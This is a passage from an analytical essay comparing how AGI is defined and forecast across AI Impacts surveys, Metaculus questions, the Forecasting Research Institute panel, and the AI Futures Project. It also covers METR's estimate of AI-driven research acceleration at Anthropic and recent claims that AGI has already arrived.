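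"Every task" ought to cover everything a nurse does at work, including noticing which patient needs her next. That would answer the possible objection that a job is more than a list of tasks.

AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so a difference in outlook between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap has also appeared in every round.

| Answers collected | People in the analysis | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
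|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. By then the answers were 21 months old and predated all the 2025 and 2026 models. Only 10% of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, as their bosses' forecasts suggest, a fuller sample would have given a date earlier than 2042.

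### What might explain the gap

Nobody knows for certain why the two dates differ so much, but the definitions aren't the only difference between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents who were thinking about wars or bans might have put FAOL later.

Disruption can't be the whole explanation. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran the original analysis of the 2023 data and found that FAOL reached a 20% chance in 2051, by which time HLMI has a better than even chance. For disruption alone to turn a 50% chance into a 20% chance, respondents would have to think it at least 60% likely that something would stop the work (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), and few people are that pessimistic about the next quarter of a century.

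The order of the questions probably matters more. People who dated FAOL first had to estimate when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. By the time they reached the main question, they were already thinking about a job that would be hard to automate. People who dated HLMI did not answer these questions first, and may have pictured the kind of self-contained exercise researchers usually use to test AI.

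In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two possibilities from their experience of testing the questions. People may think of an occupation, but not a task, as including physical work. They may also read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the question tells them not to. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, where they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

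Another result suggests that respondents didn't take "every task" literally. The survey also asked about 39 particular tasks, and the group expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. But they expected HLMI, which requires AI to do every task, in 24 years. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the group's date seems to be for something easier than HLMI as AI Impacts defined it. If so, 2047 is too early a forecast for HLMI under that definition.

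The dates for broad milestones also move more than the dates for narrow ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it may have changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of any task they could picture clearly.

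### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of the event having happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the event was to happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms describe the same probability curve, so the answers should agree.

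In 2023, people asked for a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 17 years, while people asked for a probability gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any processing.

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within set periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10 years: 10%; 20 years: 30%; 40 years: 50% |
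| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 10 years: 0%; 20 years: 2%; 50 years: 10% |

Asking respondents for the year when an event has a 90% chance of having happened may suggest to them that it is bound to happen eventually. Those with doubts can express them more easily by giving a low probability. This is a guess, though, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form of the question is more accurate. They weight the two equally, so the published 2047 is a compromise between two groups whose answers differed by 17 years for an identically worded event.

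The published date also depends on how the researchers combine the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average everyone's probabilities for each year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. They can't average the years themselves because a few people give enormous ones, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities works less well for FAOL because people's views don't cluster around a middle. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%. If half of a group is sure that something will have happened by 2100 and the other half is sure it won't, the average is 50%, even though nobody thinks the odds are even. A small shift in the size of the two camps can then move the 50% date by decades, which may be one reason the FAOL date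 has changed so much.

Adamczewski would treat HLMI and FAOL as one event and pool the answers, because readers otherwise see only half the result. Of seven papers he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He also takes the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean. Together, these two changes give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

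He is right that quoting 2047 alone is misleading, but so is 2073, because it hides the disagreement that makes the survey interesting. I would rather see both dates with their definitions, which takes one more line.

### Three events called HLMI

Summaries of these surveys are often wrong because HLMI has had several meanings. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, used it for a machine that could carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used it for machines that together beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the AI Impacts definition requires every task.

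Attaching AI Impacts' date to Müller and Bostrom's definition makes the researchers AI Impacts surveyed sound much more cautious than they were, since 2047 was their date for the hardest of the three events. The two surveys also polled different groups. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents, of whom 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI.

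An easier definition can bring the forecast date very close. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It described AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Together, two-thirds said AGI already existed or would within five years. The sample is small and the poll came almost two years after AI Impacts' last round, so the definition explains only part of the difference between their results. Still, doing "a wide range" of intellectual tasks is much easier than doing every task a worker does, including physical ones.

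### Metaculus and its checklists

Metaculus replaces the general description with a list of tests. Its *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* sets out four criteria and says that a typical college-educated person could easily meet them all. Metaculus later retitled that question to ask about the first "weakly general" AI and gave the AGI label to a harder one.

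| Criterion for "weakly general AI" | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguably met, but the contest has not run since 2019 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score met; outsiders can't check the training |
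| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Outstanding in February 2026 |

A Winograd schema is a question that takes some knowledge of the world to answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big," the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.

Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. His count is a little generous. The judges who took GPT-4.5 for a person had talked to it for five minutes, while Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the Loebner criterion as a test with reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. The limit on SAT exams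 in the training data made sense when researchers assembled that data by hand, but today's models learn from a large part of the internet, where SAT papers are easy to find, and companies rarely publish what they used.

The same system must also meet all four criteria. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it sees while playing the game. This rules out a language model connected to a separate game-playing program.

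Metaculus' harder question asks for the first "general AI system". Its tests are tougher, and one of them needs a robot.

| Criterion for "general AI system" | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio | Someone has to organise a long and expensive test |
| Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions | Robotics |
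| Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 90% on average | Wrong answers in the official key |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Developers now rarely report results on it |

The best models average over 90% on MMLU, but even an AI that knew every subject perfectly might not score the required 75% in each. Researchers who checked the exam found many mistakes in its official answers, especially in virology. Today's models would probably do very well on the programming test, but companies have moved on to harder tests and have little reason to go back.

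Either question can close without a vote if someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if its developers state confidently and credibly that it does. For the easier question, the author and two AI experts he chooses settle any dispute. For the harder one, a committee of the same kind can also declare the criteria met on its own initiative. Brockman's remark that "we're there" would not close either question, because he didn't claim that Astra could pass these tests.

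### Why a later date can mean more optimism

In July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The median for weakly general AI, the easier question, was once earlier. A trader who set up the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded a median of 18 October 2025. In September 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* showed 12 November 2027. The forecast date became more than nine months later between September 2025 and July 2026, while AI improved a great deal.

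It would be easy to conclude that forecasters had become more pessimistic, but the full distribution suggests otherwise. In September 2025 they gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by mid-December 2025 and a 75% chance that it would arrive by June 2032. By late July 2026 the early dates had passed and the question was still open. Suppose the forecasters had learned nothing else, and simply crossed out those dates and rescaled the rest. If they had spread their probability evenly between the published points, the median would have moved to about the end of 2030. It moved only to August 2028, so they had become more optimistic about the time that remained. (The calculation ignores the chance that judges might still accept a system from before July 2026.)

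The wait may also have little to do with how capable AI is, because forecasters are partly predicting when somebody will make the effort to meet the criteria. The Atari game kept the question from resolving in February, and few companies have a commercial reason to make a model explore all 24 rooms of a 1984 game under these rules. One trader in the same market bet against weak AGI because of the game and the requirement for a single system.

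80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition in Metaculus' harder question is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Because robotics lags behind, an AI might be able to do remote jobs or help with scientific research long before it can build the model car. But an AI could also pass every test without being able to work on a long project or have an original scientific idea. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters considered the same definition in 2022, their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. That was before ChatGPT, however, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on Metaculus' AGI questions have fallen from about 50 years ahead to about five, counting from 2025.

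### A definition that a panel votes on

The Forecasting Research Institute takes a third approach. Its definition is detailed, but it leaves the verdict to people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says that AGI must be a commercially available AI that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
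- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The comparison is with how people performed in 2025. If the standard instead rose as professionals used AI to get better at their jobs, it might never be reached. Requiring commercial availability could delay the date even if the technology is ready, since a company may keep a powerful model to itself for months.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

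A newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the condition that the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying each of the other figures by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that it doesn't. The unconditional chance is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% in about 2057, roughly seven years after the date in the headline. These results are approximate because each original figure is the median of a separate set of answers.

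Even the institute describes its AGI inconsistently. A footnote in the same article says the system must beat "top human performance" at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the footnote would think the experts were forecasting something harder to achieve.

The vote also requires panellists to predict what other panellists will say, which is not always what they believe. A panellist who expects the AI to exist in 2045 but thinks most of her colleagues won't admit it until 2048 should answer 2048. The panel is also part of a three-year project, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, so unless the institute extends it, there will be no panel to vote in 2050.

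In an earlier round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match when the time came. Its report presented the answers as the probabilities of each kind of progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the two are different. If everyone were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 25% of panellists to call it rapid, the average answer for "rapid" would be 25%, although nobody thought rapid progress would happen. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), another critic complained that even the "slow" description amounted to something close to AGI by 2030, which left sceptics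 with no description to choose.

The AGI question largely avoids this problem because it asks for a probability. But the panel has been too cautious about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's benchmark scores had exceeded what most of its forecasters expected, and Todd reached a similar conclusion. People who underestimate progress over a few months may well underestimate it over decades too, though benchmark scores don't show by how much.

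### A question someone can judge and a question worth asking

| Question | What has to happen | Who answers | Who decides | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, all on a computer | Volunteers | Anyone can check; three people settle disputes | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI system | Four harder tests, one with a robot | Volunteers | The same, or a committee | October 2032 |
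| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | Nobody | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | A chosen panel | A majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | Nobody | 2098 |

The definitions can't explain the whole order of this table. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost five times as much. HLMI is harder to meet on both points, yet it has the earlier date. AI Impacts' respondents may be more optimistic, or they may have read their question loosely. Comparisons within one organisation give the clearest evidence about wording. The dates for AI Impacts' two definitions were 69 years apart in 2023,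 and those for Metaculus' two lists of tests were about four years apart in July 2026.

Metaculus' questions are specific enough that someone can judge whether they have come true. Forecasters can therefore build up a record, and two people who disagree can find out who was right. But few people care about the results of tests such as playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, or base career plans or laws on them. The tests were meant to stand in for general intelligence, and the question's author admitted from the start that they set "an arguably somewhat lower bar".

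AI Impacts asks about an event that would matter enormously, but it gives no procedure for deciding whether the event has happened. Checking "every task" would take too long. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to solve this by combining a meaningful definition with a vote on whether it has been met. This works as long as the voters agree on what they see, and experts already disagree about whether today's systems are AGI.

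Short lists of tests tend to give earlier dates, partly because adding a requirement can push the date back but can't bring it forward. If a true AGI could pass all four of Metaculus' easier tests, an AI able to pass them will arrive no later than AGI, and possibly long before. Suppose each requirement has a 90% chance of being met by 2035. If they are independent, four of them have a 66% chance of all being met by then, and 20 have a 12% chance. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the actual drop would be smaller.

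Developers can also "buy" a high score on a known test, in Chollet's phrase, by training a system specifically for it. They can't do this for abilities that nobody has managed to turn into a test, such as judgement on a long project. Those abilities count towards AGI only under a broad definition.

A narrow question can still get a late date if one of its requirements will take a long time to meet. The requirement to assemble a model Ferrari probably pushes back Metaculus' date for a general AI system by years. A forecaster who cares only about office work but otherwise agrees with the site should expect AGI, as she defines it, before October 2032.

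The 2019 survey points to a possible compromise. It took its tasks from O*NET, an American government database of what people do in each occupation. Testers could draw 200 of those tasks at random, have an AI and experienced workers do each one, and ask experts to mark the results without knowing which was which. If the AI beat the median worker at 190 of them, its score would be 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, enough to conclude that it had passed the survey's 90% threshold. The trial would be slow and expensive, and some of the tasks would take months or need a body. But it would be a much better test of whether an AI can do people's work than a game from 1984, and it would cost very little compared with what companies spend on training a model.

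## Forecasts of automated AI research and of what follows it

The surveys ask when machines will be able to do nearly all work. Some forecasters start with a single job, AI research, because an AI that could do it might soon build the AIs that do the rest. This process is known as recursive self-improvement. The best-known forecasts of it come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Instead of one date for AGI, the group gives dates for several milestones, of which four matter most here:

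- An automated coder exists when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

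The first definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. A company whose AI meets this definition could still keep every engineer, because people and AI together may do more than either alone. A SAR is harder to build because it must be good enough at research that people have nothing to add.

A SAR might not be AGI, since it could run a laboratory's research and still be useless at law or medicine. TED-AI would meet most definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. A superintelligence would have to lead the best person by twice as much as the best person leads the median professional. On a scale with no upper limit where the median professional scores 50 and the best person 90, it would have to score 170. Nobody has such a scale for most kinds of work, so this definition is less exact than it looks.

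### How the dates have moved

The group became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. The group was never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, which summarises a correction the group published in January 2026. Readers often treated the title *AI 2027* as a prediction.

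By then some headlines had announced that Kokotajlo had pushed AGI back to 2034, but that was a date for superintelligence, the last of the four milestones. His median for the automated coder was late 2029. Comparing 2034 with the "2027" in the title suggests a delay of seven years, but for the automated coder the difference was less than three. Even that exaggerates the change, because it compares a date in a story with the median of a probability distribution.

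The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the group shortened its estimates only slightly. The largest change came in November, after METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

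| When | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the *AI 2027* scenario | Around the end of 2027 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Superintelligence, reported as "AGI" | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR (all the group's forecasters) | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

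The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had thought the acceleration since seen in benchmark trends and other evidence was only about 4% likely. The group calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

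The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and its dates would no longer apply if companies and governments took that advice.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless someone slows the work down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is right to move forecasts earlier, but worries that some people are overreacting, and says much of the change should have come months earlier. The AI Futures Project says the study was the biggest single influence on its new dates, so those dates depend a good deal on how reliable the study is.

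### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for the work for free.

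Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each model's score against time and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date on which most employees could start using it, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

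Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times given in Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. An outsider who watches only product launches will therefore learn late about a change of pace.

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as how it assumed task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than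 its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so if the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

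Employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas.

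In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer how much coding agents increase researchers' output from the amount of code written. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that if each line was as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. In one common model, output is multiplied by eight to the power of the share of time spent coding, so someone who codes half the time would produce about 2.8 times as much. The weak point is the assumption that lines are still as useful, because AI can easily write more of them than a job needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

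The strongest reason for doubt is that outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drove the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

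There is some support for that judgement. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

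### A doubling, or something just short of one

Anthropic's estimates were lower, but not by much. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 times and called it plausible that the company exceeded 2 times overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In September, Anthropic's document on Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which does not rule out a doubling.

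The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

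Whether the faster pace is "sustained" is open to disagreement. A few strong models in a row could raise the average for a year without changing the long-run pace, and the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more likely than a single jump. Another year of data would help settle this, but on the AI Futures Project's dates, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could already exist by then.

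I think the slower growth that Naam found in real tasks at OpenAI is a good reason to expect a SAR later than the benchmarks suggest. AI research includes messy work, such as deciding which surprising result deserves another month of study, and a company can automate much of the clear-cut work without getting close to automating that. Naam's finding therefore affects what we can infer about a SAR from METR's estimate, though it doesn't contradict the estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks at another company. I think the finding is a weak reason to doubt that AI is speeding up research now, because if AI really caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, it must already be useful in real research, at least as an assistant.

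### From automated research to everything else

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the study strongly supports the view that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderately supports the view that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's forecast relies on the first view and part of the second, because it gives TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving in the same year as a SAR.

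The argument for such a short gap goes roughly as follows:

1. A SAR can do everything AI researchers do, including choosing what to investigate.
2. A company can run many copies of it, which greatly increases the company's research effort.
3. More research effort speeds up progress, even if computing power grows no faster than before.
4. Each improvement in AI increases research effort by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
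5. The methods that result also make AI better at other kinds of cognitive work.
6. Therefore TED-AI follows soon after a SAR.

The first premise is true by definition, so objections to it are about when a SAR will exist. Many people think the main obstacle is research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. Humans are still better at this, and METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. Taste is hard to train because the reward may come only after months of work. AI could partly make up for poor taste by testing more ideas, provided each test needs few resources. If it can't, a SAR may be a long way off however fast AI writes code, though this wouldn't affect the argument about what follows a SAR.

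Software is easy to copy, but running many copies takes chips that experiments also need. A company that uses half its chips to run AI researchers has only half left to test their ideas. The second premise therefore depends on how much computing power each copy needs.

**Computing power and slow experiments.** The third premise is the most disputed. A programmer who used to spend two days writing an experiment may now spend an hour, but if the experiment runs for a week, the whole job still takes about a week instead of nine days. If half the time between model generations goes on training runs and experiments that AI can't shorten, infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace of progress. If only a tenth of the time goes on them, progress could be at most ten times as fast.

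Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, which some economists hold. More research labour has already roughly doubled the pace without computing power limiting it. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will become a problem later, which he always considered the most likely form of the objection. Some useful methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them with small experiments. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

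The fourth premise concerns whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. METR's July 2026 note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of this question. In a simplified version, suppose that each generation of AI doubles the effective research effort, but each improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last. Each generation then takes three-quarters as long as the last (1.5 ÷ 2), so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. But if each improvement takes 2.5 times as much effort as the last, each generation takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

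Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive, because a single observed doubling, which could plausibly have been anywhere from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold increase, is weak evidence that another will follow. Davidson sees some support for compounding in recent progress, which was easier than he had expected, partly because of gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Such gains may continue, or researchers may have found the easiest ones first.

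The fifth premise deserves more attention than it gets. A SAR would be an expert in improving AI, and could look for ways to make AI learn law or medicine from fewer examples. It could also generate practice problems in any field where a computer can check the answers. In other fields it would have to wait for feedback from people or real-world results. A system trained to run clinical trials, for example, would have to wait five years to learn whether its drug had helped patients over that time. TED-AI must match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a few slow fields could delay it.

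The need for physical work is a weaker objection to this argument, because TED-AI doesn't need a body. But physical work still matters if premise 3 fails and progress needs more computing power, because companies must then make chips and build data centres and power stations. AI could improve the designs and the planning, but it couldn't do the construction until someone had built enough robots.

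### When the choice of definition matters

If every premise holds, people who define AGI differently may still expect it at nearly the same time. An example using the simplified model assumes that an automated coder exists in January 2028, the next generation of AI takes 12 months, and each later milestone comes three generations after the one before.

| Milestone | Each generation takes 0.75 times as long as the last | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.25 times as long |
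|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| SAR | April 2030 | January 2031 | October 2031 |
| TED-AI | April 2031 | January 2034 | April 2039 |
| Superintelligence | September 2031 | January 2037 | October 2053 |

If two people agreed on everything except whether "AGI" means a SAR or superintelligence, their dates for it would be 17 months apart with strong feedback and 22 years apart with weak feedback. The dates aren't predictions, since the assumptions are invented, but the same small difference in feedback would also widen the gap between the milestones under many other assumptions.

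This helps explain why some forecasters with short timelines seem relaxed about definitions. In November 2026 Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, up from his earlier 50%. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance by the same date for TED-AI, a far harder milestone that requires matching the best experts at almost everything. These estimates come from different forecasters, so their similarity may partly reflect differences in optimism. But forecasters who expect strong feedback will tend to give the two milestones similar dates, while those who expect weak feedback need to specify which milestone they mean.

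The milestones come close together only where more research is enough to reach them. Full automation of labour includes nursing and plumbing, so it would also need many robots and factories to make them. Transformative AI might come soon after TED-AI if its effects came through software, but later if they depended on new drugs, buildings or laws. Someone who expected a SAR and superintelligence in the same year could therefore still expect full automation of labour a decade or more later.

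A deliberate slowdown could also separate the milestones. If governments stopped companies from using a SAR to train its successors, the world might have automated AI research for years without reaching TED-AI, even if the feedback would otherwise have been strong.

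## Claims that AGI has already arrived

All these forecasters treat AGI as still to come. Others say it is already here, and they became more vocal after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim either.

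Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year, when he put himself at "70 to 80% there" in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He expected that within a couple of years AI would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Astra probably doesn't meet that standard. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a workflow with many steps. Those tasks may be harder than ordinary office work, but Astra failed more than half of the AutomationBench set.

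Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, which he plainly did, since Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models.

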